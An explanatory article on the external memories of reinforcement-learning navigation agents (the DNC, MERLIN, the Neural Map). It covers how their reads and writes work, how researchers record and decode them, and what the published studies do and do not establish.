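# Reading the external memories of navigation agents

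## What is an external memory, and what can be recorded from it?

In machine learning, an external memory is a store of vectors (lists of numbers) kept separate from the neural network that uses it. The network reads from the store and usually writes to it as it works. Researchers have built such memories into agents that learn to find their way through mazes and simulated rooms. Well-known designs include the differentiable neural computer, a general-purpose network with a read-write memory; the Neural Map, a grid-shaped memory introduced in *Neural Map* (Parisotto and Salakhutdinov, 2017); and MERLIN, an agent presented in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018). Each read or write in these systems is an explicit operation on particular rows of the store, so researchers can record it and later examine what the agent stored and when it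 retrieved it.

### An agent that cannot see enough

One of Parisotto and Salakhutdinov's test mazes shows why an agent would need a memory. A tile near the start is either green or blue, and two goals, one red and one teal, are elsewhere in the maze. If the tile is green, the red goal gives a reward and the teal goal gives a penalty; if the tile is blue, these are reversed. The agent sees a strip fifteen squares long and three wide in front of it, and walls block its view. By the time a goal comes into view, the tile may be far out of sight, so an agent that reacted only to its current view would have to guess which goal gives the reward.

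These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which Ramani (2019) describes in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, but isn't told which move is correct. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. The resulting rule for turning observations into actions is called the agent's policy.

The problem with the tile is called partial observability. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes an environment that has a true state at each step and an agent that receives only an observation produced by that state. One observation is not always enough to choose the best action, so the policy has to depend on a compressed form of the observation history. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) shows how much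 an agent can depend on memory. Its agents had no vision and sensed only their own movement, yet they reached a given point in houses they had never visited about 95% of the time. When the experimenters limited the agents' memory to the latest observation, success fell to nearly zero.

The crudest remedy is to give the network its last few frames at once. A well-known Atari-playing agent received four. This does not help if the tile appeared forty frames ago.

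### The LSTM state

A more common remedy is a recurrent network, which passes a vector to itself from one step to the next. Recurrent networks and transformers are still the most widely used memories in partially observable reinforcement learning, according to *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The recurrent network that matters most here is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its state consists of two vectors, *h* and *c*, which it recomputes at every step from the new observation and the old state:

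(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ) = LSTM(*o*ₜ, (*h*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ₋₁))

The network multiplies each number in *c* by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1, then adds a new quantity scaled by an "input gate". When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, a number can stay almost unchanged for a long time.

Everything the agent carries forward has to fit into this state, which in the blind agents was 3,072 numbers. The colour of the tile might be stored in one of them, or spread over hundreds that also carry something else. The whole state feeds into every step, so an observer also cannot see when the agent uses the colour. Ramani similarly objects that recurrent networks do not store observations as discrete entities, which leaves no single past observation to compare with the present one.

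Researchers first built external memories mostly for engineering reasons. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, point out that the number of trainable weights in an LSTM grows with the square of its memory size. Adding rows to an external memory adds storage without adding weights.

### How a read works

The basic scheme comes from Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*. The memory is a table *M* with *N* rows, each holding one vector. A controller, the network that issues the reads and writes, produces a read weighting: one number *w*(*i*) for each row, none negative, all summing to 1. The read returns the weighted sum of the rows:

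*r* = Σᵢ *w*(*i*) *M*(*i*)

The network reads and writes every row of the memory, "just to different extents" (Olah and Carter, 2016, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*). This allows it to be trained by gradient descent, which improves a network through small adjustments. A hard choice between row 7 and row 8 can't be adjusted slightly.

In content-based addressing the weights come from a comparison. The controller sends out a key *k*, a vector of the same length as a row, along with a positive number β, the key strength. The memory system computes the cosine similarity between the key and each row, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It multiplies each similarity by β and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

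*w*(*i*) = exp(β · cos(*k*, *M*(*i*))) / Σⱼ exp(β · cos(*k*, *M*(*j*)))

Suppose a memory has three rows, with similarities to the key of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At strength 1, the exponentials are about 2.46, 1.65 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The read is a blend, and more than half of it comes from rows other than the best match. At strength 10, the exponentials are about 8,103, 148 and 2.7, and the weights become 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, so the read is nearly a lookup of the first row.

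The largest weight in a recording therefore isn't enough to conclude that the agent "recalled row 1". The share of weight that the best match receives also depends on the size of the memory. If one row has similarity 0.9 and the other 999 have similarity 0.1, the best match receives about 0.2% of the weight at strength 1 and about 75% at strength 10.

MERLIN uses this method, and *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) still does. The Neural Map uses a slightly simpler version, with a dot product instead of the cosine and no separate strength.

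Writing works similarly, with a write weighting that sets how strongly each row changes. In the 2014 design, the controller also sends an erase vector, which removes part of the old contents, and an add vector, which inserts new ones. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that agents under partial observability must rewrite outdated information as well as retain what is still current.

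Another method, position-based addressing, chooses a row by where the agent is standing. The Neural Map, for example, writes only to the cell that corresponds to the agent's current position in the maze. Position-based addressing is easy to confuse with what Graves and colleagues call "location-based" addressing, in which the controller shifts its focus from one row to a neighbouring row. They use "location" to mean a slot in the memory rather than a place in the world.

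### Four things to record

At each step a researcher can save the following:

- The write weighting, which tells when the agent stored something and in which rows.
- The contents of the rows. These are what there is to be found in the memory, whether or not the agent ever goes looking for it.
- The read weighting. From this one can tell which rows contributed to a read, at what moment, and how sharply the read was focused.
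- The returned vector, which is what the controller actually received. When the read is a blend, this may resemble no row at all.

Graves and colleagues plotted these records for a copying task, in which a network receives a string of random binary vectors and must then reproduce it. The network focused each write sharply on a single row, moving along the rows as the input came in. During the output phase, it read the same rows in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those it had written. From this evidence, they wrote the network's procedure as a dozen lines of pseudocode.

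Records of this kind can also help explain a mistake. In another task, the network had to predict the next bit of a sequence from the five bits before it, and it seemed to keep a running count for each five-bit pattern in a separate memory location. Before one bad prediction, the preceding bits were 01101, but the network appears to have read the location it used for 01111.

A recorded read doesn't show that the agent needed anything from memory, because the weights must sum to 1 and so this kind of read always returns something. The controller may also have a memory of its own, which these records don't capture. Graves and colleagues list it as an advantage of non-recurrent controllers that their pattern of reads and writes is usually easier to interpret than the internal state of a recurrent network. They compare a recurrent controller's state to a processor's registers and the external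 memory to its RAM. MERLIN's controllers are LSTMs, and such an agent could keep the colour of the tile in its LSTM state all the way to the goal without ever reading it from a row.

### What a decoder can establish

A recorded row, like an LSTM state, is only a list of numbers. To find out what information the numbers hold, researchers train a decoder, or probe, which is a small model that takes the agent's internal numbers as input and predicts a fact the researchers already know from the simulator. The agent does not change during this training. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), for example, trained a linear classifier to predict from an LSTM state which part of a maze the agent was in. In one trajectory, the predictions were uncertain at first and became nearly perfect as the agent saw more of the maze.

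Spatial facts can be allocentric, meaning they use the coordinates of the world (the goal is in the north-east corner), or egocentric, meaning they are relative to the agent (the goal is ahead and to the left). *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trained separate decoders for each kind to see which frame of reference its agent used internally.

A decoder's score means little without a baseline. Wijmans and colleagues decoded with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision, which is a strong result because guessing gives 50%. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) decoded the direction of the goal with an average error of about 60 degrees, which is much less impressive because a random guess is off by 90. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes further checks. One is to train a decoder on a network with random weights, since even that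 network carries a fair amount of decodable information. Another is to train the decoder on randomised labels and see how well it does, since a flexible decoder may memorise its training examples.

If a decoder passes all of these tests, we know that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. As Belinkov explains, this is because the decoder is trained separately from the original network, without reference to how the network uses its representations.

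*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which a value can be decoded from a unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers and outputs their sum. It has three internal units. The first holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third input alone. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The output comes only from the second unit, so the network still answers 9 if the 5 is changed to 100. Yet a decoder could read the 5 from the first unit without error, which could wrongly suggest that the network gets its answer by adding the first two numbers and then the third.

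An intervention deliberately changes a number to see whether behaviour changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that claims that a model uses information need evidence from interventions or from something else beyond ordinary probing. The problem also arises outside toy networks. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on part of BAGEL, a multimodal model, was informative, but interventions on the same representation had no selective effect on spatial behaviour. The paper interprets this to mean that the spatial information was present but entangled with the model's general abilities.

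The same limit holds for decoders trained on the rows of an external memory, although the read weighting can help rule out some rows. If weighted reads are the only way out of the memory and every read gave a row almost no weight, then that row had almost no influence on the agent, however well a decoder can read it. A high weight does not show that a row influenced the agent, because the controller may ignore the vector it receives.

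### Who chose the address?

A person may be able to interpret a row's address, meaning what that row stands for, without being able to interpret its contents. In the Neural Map, each cell stands for a patch of the maze, but the cell holds a vector produced by a neural network, 32 numbers long in the tile maze. A person can easily find the cell for the north-east corner, but still not know what the agent recorded about that corner. In the copying task, the contents were easy to interpret because they matched the inputs, while the addresses were just one row after another.

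It also matters whether the network itself learned where to write. Graves and colleagues gave a network twenty vectors, each with a priority number, and trained it to output the top sixteen in order, without specifying where to store them. In the recorded writes, a simple linear function of the priority closely predicted each vector's row, and the network then read the rows in sequence. Because the network had learned these locations in training, they are evidence that it had learned to sort by placement.

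MERLIN, by contrast, is designed to write to row 1 at step 1, row 2 at step 2, and so on. A plot of its write weighting would be a perfect diagonal, as orderly as the plot from the copying task, but it would show nothing about what MERLIN had learned. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov likewise designed the Neural Map to write at the agent's current position. They also describe memory networks that keep a fixed number of recent observations, where the designer fully determines the writing and training shapes only the reading.

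Some designs fix part of the writing process and leave the rest to training. In the system of Rae and colleagues, the controller can write only to the rows it has just read or to the least recently used row, but it learns how to weigh these options and whether to write at all. A preference for updating the rows just read would therefore be informative about the network, but the absence of writes to other rows would not, because the design rules them out. In MERLIN and the Neural Map, the write addresses are fixed in advance, but the contents of the rows and the content-based reads depend on training, so studying them can reveal what the network learned.

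## What do the reads and writes of a differentiable neural computer show?

The designers of MERLIN and the Neural Map fixed where each write goes. In the differentiable neural computer, or DNC, both the write addresses and the read addresses depend on training. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) presented the DNC as the successor to the neural Turing machine in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. They plotted its reads and writes as it worked on a transport map and a block puzzle. The plots are unusually easy to follow, partly because of the DNC's design and partly because both problems consist of symbols.

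### How a DNC writes

At each step the controller, usually an LSTM, receives the new input together with whatever it read one step earlier. It sends out a long vector of settings for the memory, including keys, gates and the content to store. A write then changes number *j* of row *i* as follows:

*M*[*i*, *j*] ← *M*[*i*, *j*] (1 − *w*[*i*] *e*[*j*]) + *w*[*i*] *v*[*j*]

Here *w* is the write weighting, *e* the erase vector and *v* the new content. If *w*[*i*] is 1 and *e* is all ones, *v* completely replaces row *i*. If *w*[*i*] is 0, the row stays as it was.

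The neural Turing machine already wrote in this way, but it had no means of keeping new writes off rows that were still in use. The DNC therefore keeps a usage figure between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing to a row raises its figure. Each read head also has a free gate *f*, and when the gate is open, the rows that the head has just read become available again:

*u*ₜ[*i*] = (*u*[*i*] + *w*[*i*] − *u*[*i*] *w*[*i*]) · Πᵣ (1 − *f*ᵣ *w*ᵣ[*i*])

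On the right, *u* and *w* are the usage and the write weighting from the previous step, and *w*ᵣ[*i*] is the weight that read head *r* gave to row *i* at that step.

The memory system sorts the rows by usage and computes an allocation weighting, which favours the emptiest row. Each row's weight is 1 minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of any emptier rows. With three rows at usage 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and 0. These sum to 0.82, so the write is slightly weaker than a full one. If every row has usage 1, all the weights are zero, and the network has to free a row before it can allocate another.

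Two more gates produce the final write weighting:

*w* = *g*ʷ [*g*ᵃ *a* + (1 − *g*ᵃ) *c*]

Here *a* is the allocation weighting and *c* is a content weighting computed from a write key. The allocation gate *g*ᵃ sets the balance between writing to a fresh row and revising an existing one. The write gate *g*ʷ scales the whole write, so the memory does not change when *g*ʷ is 0.

The controller learns how to set the gates and keys during training, but a fixed formula picks the free row. If a DNC stores something in row 14, the number 14 means nothing. The fact that the write gate and the allocation gate were both open is informative, because the network could have ignored the input or merged it into a row already in use.

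Graves and colleagues tested whether the network could reuse rows by giving it a memory that was too small. It had to copy ten sequences, fifty vectors in all, with only ten rows. In the recording, the allocation gate opened while a sequence came in, the free gate opened while the network reproduced it, and the network reused the same rows for later sequences. Anyone who looked only at the final contents would have found at most ten of the fifty vectors. Freed rows can also mislead, because freeing a row lowers its usage figure but leaves its contents unchanged until the next write. A decoder could therefore recover a vector that the network had already released.

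### How it reads

The neural Turing machine could step through its rows in numerical order, but once it jumped to a distant row, it lost the order of the writes before and after the jump. The DNC records the order separately, in a table called the temporal link matrix, *L*. The entry *L*[*i*, *j*] is close to 1 if row *i* was the next row written after row *j*:

*L*[*i*, *j*] ← (1 − *w*[*i*] − *w*[*j*]) *L*[*i*, *j*] + *w*[*i*] *p*[*j*]

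The weighting *p* marks the row written last, and the diagonal of *L* stays at zero. The first term removes old links to and from a row when the network writes to it, and the second adds the new link. If the network writes to row 5, then row 2, then row 9, the matrix links 5 to 2 and 2 to 9, even if many steps without writing came in between.

Each read head can use this matrix to move from the rows it read last. Multiplying its previous read weighting by *L* gives a forward weighting *f*, and multiplying by the transpose of *L* gives a backward weighting *b*. A content weighting *c* comes from a key, as in the neural Turing machine. The controller mixes the three with a read mode, which is a set of three positive numbers that sum to 1:

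*w* = π₁ *b* + π₂ *c* + π₃ *f*

The read mode is worth recording because it shows whether a head reached its rows because they resembled a key or because they came next in the order of writing. A DNC read can also return almost nothing, unlike a pure content read, whose weights must sum to 1. For example, if a head is on the row written last, there is no next row, so its forward weighting is zero.

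The values that the read heads return affect the output in two ways. A linear layer adds them to the controller's output at the same step, and the controller receives them as input at the next step.

### A route through the London Underground

Graves and colleagues trained DNCs on randomly generated graphs and then tested them, without retraining, on a map of the interchange stations in central London. The network received the map as an unordered list of 84 connections, each a triple giving a station, the station it leads to, and the line. In the traversal task, the network then received a question giving a starting station and a sequence of lines, and had to list every connection along the route. One route starts at Bond Street, takes the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two, and ends back at Bond Street.

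The DNC averaged 98.8% on random seven-step traversals but only 55.3% across all four-step shortest-path problems. The best LSTM from an extensive search never progressed to the Underground tasks. It reached only 37% on the first traversal lesson, the easiest training task, after almost two million examples.

The paper plots a single run to show how the DNC solved the traversal task on a fragment of the map with seven stations and eighteen connections. As the connections arrived, the network wrote each one to a separate row. It then wrote the seven instructions, which began at Victoria, to further rows. While the network answered, one read head worked mostly in forward mode and retrieved the instructions in the order they were written. The other looked up the stations by content. By the last step, the route had reached Oxford Circus, and the remaining instruction was to go one stop east on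 the Central line. The second head's key decoded as a triple with no destination, and the row it read decoded as the complete triple, with Tottenham Court Road as the destination.

The researchers trained the decoder, a simple linear classifier called logistic regression, on 40,000 vectors that the network had written. For each vector, the correct answer was the triple that arrived at the same step. Applying the same decoder to the keys is reasonable because a content read matches keys against rows, so the two have to share a code. The paper is less clear about the row labels. Its caption says that logistic regression can recover the triple in each row and refers to the labels on the plot, but according to the methods section, those labels are the input triples, each printed beside the row that received the strongest write at that step. The labels therefore show where the network wrote when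 a triple arrived, and only the decoded key and the decoded row are evidence about content. Neither the caption nor the methods section gives the decoder's accuracy.

A plot of one run also doesn't show whether the network always works this way. In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) criticised existing work on such networks for stopping at "shallow, single-case visualization without any further verification". Working with a neural Turing machine and a stack-shaped memory, they averaged the records of 500 inputs and wrote down the strategy that the averages suggested. They then labelled the vector in each row with the item that this strategy would have put there. Vectors with the same label formed tight clusters when the strategy was right, but the labels were jumbled when they used a wrong strategy for comparison.

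Graves and colleagues did not do this for the Underground, but they did test one prediction of their interpretation. If the network needs a separate row for each connection, it should fail when the connections outnumber the rows. They trained a DNC with 256 rows, then tested it with different numbers of rows and graphs of different sizes. The number of rows it needed closely followed the number of connections. I find this test more convincing than the plot because it shows how changing the memory affects the answers, and it covers many graphs. It supports the claim about storage but provides less evidence about how the two read heads divide the work, which still rests on the single run. For shortest paths, where the network failed on nearly half the test cases, they offer a video that they say "suggests" a search outwards from both ends until a connecting path appears.

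The network's task differed from navigating the tile maze. The network received the whole map as symbols before the question came, and it didn't have to look around or move. It learned by supervised learning, in which training compares the network's answers with correct ones. The symbolic map also made the rows easy to label, because every row had a known triple to match. A row written from a camera image in a corridor has no ready-made label.

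### A plan in the block puzzle

The block puzzle is closer to an agent's task because the network learned it by reinforcement. The board is a three-by-three grid with up to six numbered blocks. At the start of an episode, before it can move any blocks, the network receives several goals, each named by a letter. Each goal is a set of constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2", which arrive one per step. A cue then gives the letter of one goal, chosen at random, and the network has to rearrange the blocks to satisfy it. It sees the entire board throughout, so it only has to remember the instructions. Graves and colleagues trained twenty DNCs and twenty LSTMs on a series of increasingly hard versions, and only the DNC could complete the series.

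*Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) plots an example in which the network wrote the constraints of goals G, T, C and A to successive groups of memory rows. When the cue was T, the read heads focused on the rows that held goal T. The paper compares the stored goals to subroutines in a computer, any of which the network can run on request.

More surprisingly, a decoder could predict the network's first move from what it had stored in memory, which could be about sixty steps earlier. In each of 800 episodes, the researchers selected the rows that received a read weight above 0.01 when the cue arrived. They averaged the contents of those rows, as they stood just after the network had last written to them, into one vector. On episodes not seen in training, a logistic regression predicted the first move from this vector with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing from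 how often each move occurs.

Graves and colleagues conclude that the network had written its decision to memory before acting on it, and so had learned to make a plan. Their analysis uses only rows that the network later read, so the result can't come from information that was stored but never read. If the conclusion is right, the network must have prepared for several goals, because the cue had not yet specified which one to pursue.

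A weaker explanation is that the rows record the constraints and the board but no decision. The network can see the board while it stores a goal, and the board does not change before the cue. Since the constraints and the board together determine which first moves are good, a decoder might predict the move fairly well from a row that recorded only those two. Guessing from move frequencies is too weak a baseline to exclude this. A better baseline would be the same decoder trained directly on the constraints and the board. A linear classifier would probably do poorly on that input, since the best move depends on how the blocks are stacked, but the paper does not report the comparison. It also does not report an intervention, such as replacing the contents of these rows with those from an episode that called for a different first move.

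Even so, the result matters for anyone who hopes to read a memory as a record of places and events. The network controls what it writes, so it may store information inferred from its observations. A decoder that looks only for what the agent saw would miss this.

### DNCs that steer a robot

In *Neural Network Memory Architectures for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Chen, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) gave a DNC to a simulated robot on a grid. The robot enters a long passage that may be closed at the far end, and its laser range finder reaches only five metres. If the end is closed, the robot has to back out. Its readings are the same on the way out as on the way in, so the right move depends on whether it has already seen the end. The networks learned by imitating A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, on passages up to 20 metres long.

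On passages of 20 to 120 metres, the plain DNC reached the goal in about 55% of episodes. An LSTM without external memory always reached it, although it often turned round before the end of the passage. A DNC trained with a penalty on large weights also always reached the goal, and it matched the planner almost exactly. Chen and colleagues conclude that external memory is superior, but they did not train an LSTM with the same penalty, so the improvement may be due to the penalty alone.

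An earlier version of their task turned out to need no internal memory. The planner's routes entered the passage along the middle and left near the walls. The network learned to go in when far from the walls and come out when close to them, so the robot's position stored the fact that it had to leave. Chen and colleagues narrowed the passages to prevent this. An agent that used its position this way could navigate well while its external memory held nothing useful, and a researcher who examined only that memory would not learn how it did so.

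Chen and colleagues did not publish the reads and writes of their DNC. They plotted the last layer before the output, which combines signals from the LSTM and the memory, so the plot can't separate the two. They also did not pass error signals back through the external memory from one step to the next, so it is doubtful that training taught the network to store things for later use.

Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, added a planning module in front of the DNC. Their agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of a grid. The module estimates how good each visible square is as a step towards the goal, and passes these estimates to the controller of a DNC with 32 rows of eight numbers. This network, the MACN, also learned from expert paths. Khan and colleagues compared it with a version that has an LSTM in place of the DNC, which makes it possible to see what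 the external memory adds:

| Task | Success with a DNC | Success with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles, 16 × 16 | 96.3% | 88.1% |
| Grid with obstacles, 32 × 32 | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Grid with obstacles, 64 × 64 | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| Search in a graph of 9 nodes | 100% | 98% |
| Search in a graph of 36 nodes | 89.4% | 78% |

The DNC does better in every comparison, and its lead is greater on the larger problems. But it needs the planning module. On the grids, a DNC given ordinary image features instead almost never reached the goal. A simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner reached its goal 71.3% of the time with the MACN and 59.7% with the DNC on image features. Khan and colleagues trained and tested the robot on the same map, changing only the starting points and goals.

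The table doesn't include the task whose memory they inspected, in which the agent has to follow a tunnel to its dead end and come back out. After training on tunnels 20 squares long, the MACN succeeded in every test, in tunnels up to 330 squares long. Memory snapshots stay the same as the agent moves down the tunnel. They change when the dead end comes into view, when the agent leaves the tunnel, and when it turns towards the goal.

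Khan and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the spatial structure of the tunnel. The snapshots suggest to me that the memory records only two or three events, since it stays constant for hundreds of squares and so is not recording how far the agent has gone. This would explain why the length of the tunnel made no difference. According to the paper, the task requires only three stored states: entered, seen the end, and left. The researchers also penalised large weights in the memory access to avoid overfitting, which may be partly why the memory changed so seldom.

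It is also unclear whether the agent needed these notes. The version with an LSTM matched the planner's path length in tunnels of 32 and 64 squares, as the DNC version did. The DNC's controller is also an LSTM and could have held three states without the external memory. So the published snapshots come from a task on which the external memory made no measurable difference at those lengths. The paper shows no snapshots from the large grids, where the memory did make a difference. It also does not show write weightings, read weightings or read modes for any task, and it does not train a decoder on the rows or intervene on them.

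Neither of these robot studies provides a moving agent's equivalent of the Underground plot, which covers a network that answers questions. Wang and colleagues wrote more generally in 2019 that the interpretation of recurrent networks was well studied, but that researchers had paid little attention to networks with external memories.

### Why MERLIN's designers did not use a full DNC

Wayne and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the DNC, compared MERLIN with several agents, including a DNC agent. They ran the DNC agent only on a card-matching game with short episodes, and left it out of the navigation tasks because of the computation it required. The link matrix has an entry for every pair of memory rows, so doubling the number of rows quadruples its size. MERLIN's longest task lasts six minutes at fifteen steps a second, or 5,400 steps. With one row per step, the DNC would have to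 update about 29 million entries at every step. The largest memories in the original DNC experiments had 512 rows, or about 262,000 entries in the link matrix.

This limit applies to the exact version of the DNC, as Wayne and colleagues acknowledge with the words "if no approximations are made". Graves and colleagues had already described an approximation that keeps only the few strongest links for each row. Eight links per row appeared to be enough, whatever the size of the memory. With this approximation, storage grows in proportion to the number of rows, and computation grows only slightly faster than storage. They saw no systematic loss of performance on a copying task. A DNC agent with a long memory was therefore possible in 2018, with some extra engineering.

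A memory also makes learning harder. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019), which trains a maze agent with a different kind of memory, points out that the agent has to learn how to access its memory while it is still gathering experience. Khan and colleagues say they added a planning module because it is difficult to learn memory access and planning at the same time.

MERLIN's memory is a simplified DNC. It keeps the content-based reads but drops the link matrix, the read modes and the learned write gates. It measures usage only by how much the heads have read each row, and this matters only when the memory is full and the system has to overwrite a row. Recordings of MERLIN therefore can't show a head following the order of writing, as in the Underground example, or the network skipping a write because it has learned not to store an observation.

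## What does a memory laid out as a map contain?

In a DNC, a row's number means nothing by itself, because the memory system fills whichever row is free. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov arranged the rows of a DNC-style memory in a grid so that each cell stands for a patch of the maze, and several later designs do much the same. An observer can tell which patch a cell stands for, but can't tell from the layout alone what the agent has stored there. Most of the evidence about what agents store consists of pictures of single episodes.

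### How the Neural Map reads and writes

The Neural Map, *M*, is a grid of cells that each hold a vector of the same length. A scaling function converts the agent's coordinates into a cell, so the agent occupies exactly one cell at every step.

Each step begins with a global read. A convolutional network, the kind that processes images by sliding small filters over them, compresses the whole map into one vector, *r*.

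The context read comes next. It is a content-based lookup, in which the network builds a key *q* from *r* and from *s*, its encoding of the current view, and compares that key with every cell:

*q* = *W* [*s*, *r*]

α(*x*, *y*) = exp(*q* · *M*(*x*, *y*)) / Σᵢⱼ exp(*q* · *M*(*i*, *j*))

*c* = Σ α(*x*, *y*) *M*(*x*, *y*)

Here *W* is a table of trained weights, and the last sum runs over all cells. The numbers α are the read weighting, one for each cell, so a researcher can draw them as shading on a plan of the maze.

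The agent then writes to the cell it occupies, (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ). A neural network *f* computes a new vector from the view, both reads and the cell's old contents:

*w* = *f*([*s*, *r*, *c*, *M*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)])

This vector replaces the cell's old contents, and every other cell stays the same. Finally, another network uses *r*, *c* and *w* to choose an action.

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov also built a version with a gentler write, based on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The network proposes new contents *ŵ* and mixes them with the old:

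*ŵ* = tanh(*A*[*s*, *r*, *c*] + *B*(ρ ⊙ *M*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)))

*w* = (1 − *z*) ⊙ *M*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) + *z* ⊙ *ŵ*

*A* and *B* are trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. At each step, the network computes the gates ρ and *z*, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. ρ sets how much the old contents count in the proposal. Where *z* is near 0, the write barely changes the old number. An agent with this write can therefore return to a cell without erasing what it stored there, and recording *z* would show whether it had learned to do so.

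The read weighting α covers only the context read, which is one of the routes from the map to the action. The global read *r* takes in every cell and has no weights to record, and the agent's own cell also reaches the action through *w*. A cell with a near-zero weight in the context read may therefore still affect the agent through *r*.

The design also needs something outside the network to supply the agent's position. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov call this a major disadvantage, and they describe an egocentric version that needs only the agent's velocity. When the agent moves by (*u*, *v*), the whole map shifts by (−*u*, −*v*), so the agent stays at the centre and always writes to the central cell. Contents shifted past the edge are lost, and cells filled with zeros enter on the opposite side. Recordings are harder to compare because the same doorway occupies a different cell after every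 move, and an observer has to undo the shifts before checking whether the contents of its cell have changed.

### Success in the tile maze

The main test was the maze with the green or blue tile. The map had 15 by 15 cells with 32 numbers in each. After 160 million training steps, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov tested their agents on 1,000 mazes not used in training. They compared the Neural Map with an LSTM and with a memory network that searches its last 32 observations.

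The size of the map's advantage depends on the version of the paper. In the first version, from February 2017, the LSTM did badly. In the version that Parisotto and Salakhutdinov presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018, it did nearly as well as the plain Neural Map:

| Memory | Held-out mazes solved, 2017 version | Held-out mazes solved, 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
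| LSTM | 57.4% | 91.4% |
| Memory network, last 32 observations | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Neural Map, plain write | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Neural Map, gated write | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The Neural Map's figures are identical in the two versions, but the baselines changed, and the gated map's lead over the LSTM fell from 39 points to 5. On the larger mazes (13 to 15 squares across), the lead was still about 11 points in 2018 (94.0% against 83.4%). The same researchers later overturned the 2017 LSTM result, so it does not prove that an LSTM cannot do this task.

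The later version also tests smaller maps and the egocentric design. An agent with a gated map of 8 by 8 cells solved 97.3% of the held-out mazes, although each cell covers several squares of a large maze. An agent with the egocentric map solved 95.5% or 82.7%, depending on whether it also received its position as an input.

We can infer from the Neural Map agent's success in this maze, without a picture of its memory, that the colour of the tile is somewhere in the map. An agent that always found a goal but ignored the tile would pick the right one about half the time, and the Neural Map agent picks it far more often. It has no LSTM in this experiment, so the map is the only thing it carries from one step to the next. It could walk back and look at the tile again, but without a memory it would lose the colour on the way to the goal.

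The argument does not establish where the colour is stored. The write takes both reads as inputs, so the network could copy the colour into every cell it enters. It could also leave the colour in one cell and fetch it when needed. Both strategies would solve the maze, but they would produce quite different memories.

### What lit up at the goal

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov plotted the context weights at several moments of one episode. The tile was blue, so the teal goal was the right one. When the agent came upon the red goal, the weights were weakly concentrated on the cell where it had observed the tile. They were strongly concentrated there when it first saw the teal goal. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov conclude that the agent uses the context read to keep track of the tile.

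This is evidence that the network fetched the colour from one place. The position signal determined which cell the record went to, but the network learned in training what to write there and how to produce a key that matched the cell when a goal came into view.

The bright cell marks where the agent was standing when it saw the tile, rather than where the tile is. These two positions can be far apart in a maze where the agent sees up to fifteen squares ahead. Because the Neural Map stores what the agent saw at the position it saw it from, an object seen from two sides leaves traces in two cells.

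A spot that stands out from its surroundings can represent a small part of the read. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov describe the brightness of the faint glow only in words, without giving weights. Suppose that the tile's cell has some score against the key and the other 224 cells all score 0. An equal share would be 0.4% per cell. A score of 2 gives the tile's cell about 3% of the weight, which would stand out in a picture even though the other cells hold 97%. A score of 5 gives it about 40%.

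The difference between the two goals also needs an explanation, because the agent needs the tile's colour at the red goal as much as at the teal one, to know to walk past. The brightness itself may tell the agent what to do. If training made the key for "teal goal in view" similar to the vector for "blue tile" and the key for "red goal in view" dissimilar to it, a strong match would mean "go in" and a weak match would mean "keep looking". The weak match at the red goal would then not be a sign that the agent had partly forgotten the tile. It is also possible that the colour had already reached the agent through the global read, which would make the context read partly redundant.

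Running the same maze with a green tile would help decide between these accounts. The first predicts that the tile's cell would light up at the red goal and stay faint at the teal one. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov do not report this test. They also do not report how often the weights peak at the tile's cell across the 1,000 held-out mazes, though they could have counted this, so the episode is only an illustration.

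### Why the Doom agent needed an LSTM as well

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov then rebuilt the task in three dimensions, using the video game Doom. The color of a torch near the start, red or green, indicates which of two towers the agent should look for. In the 2017 version, they trained each agent in one maze and tested it in six others. The agent with a Neural Map reached the right tower in 66.6% of episodes in the unseen mazes, compared with 52.4% for the LSTM, 60.3% for a memory network over 16 observations, and 22.1% for random actions.

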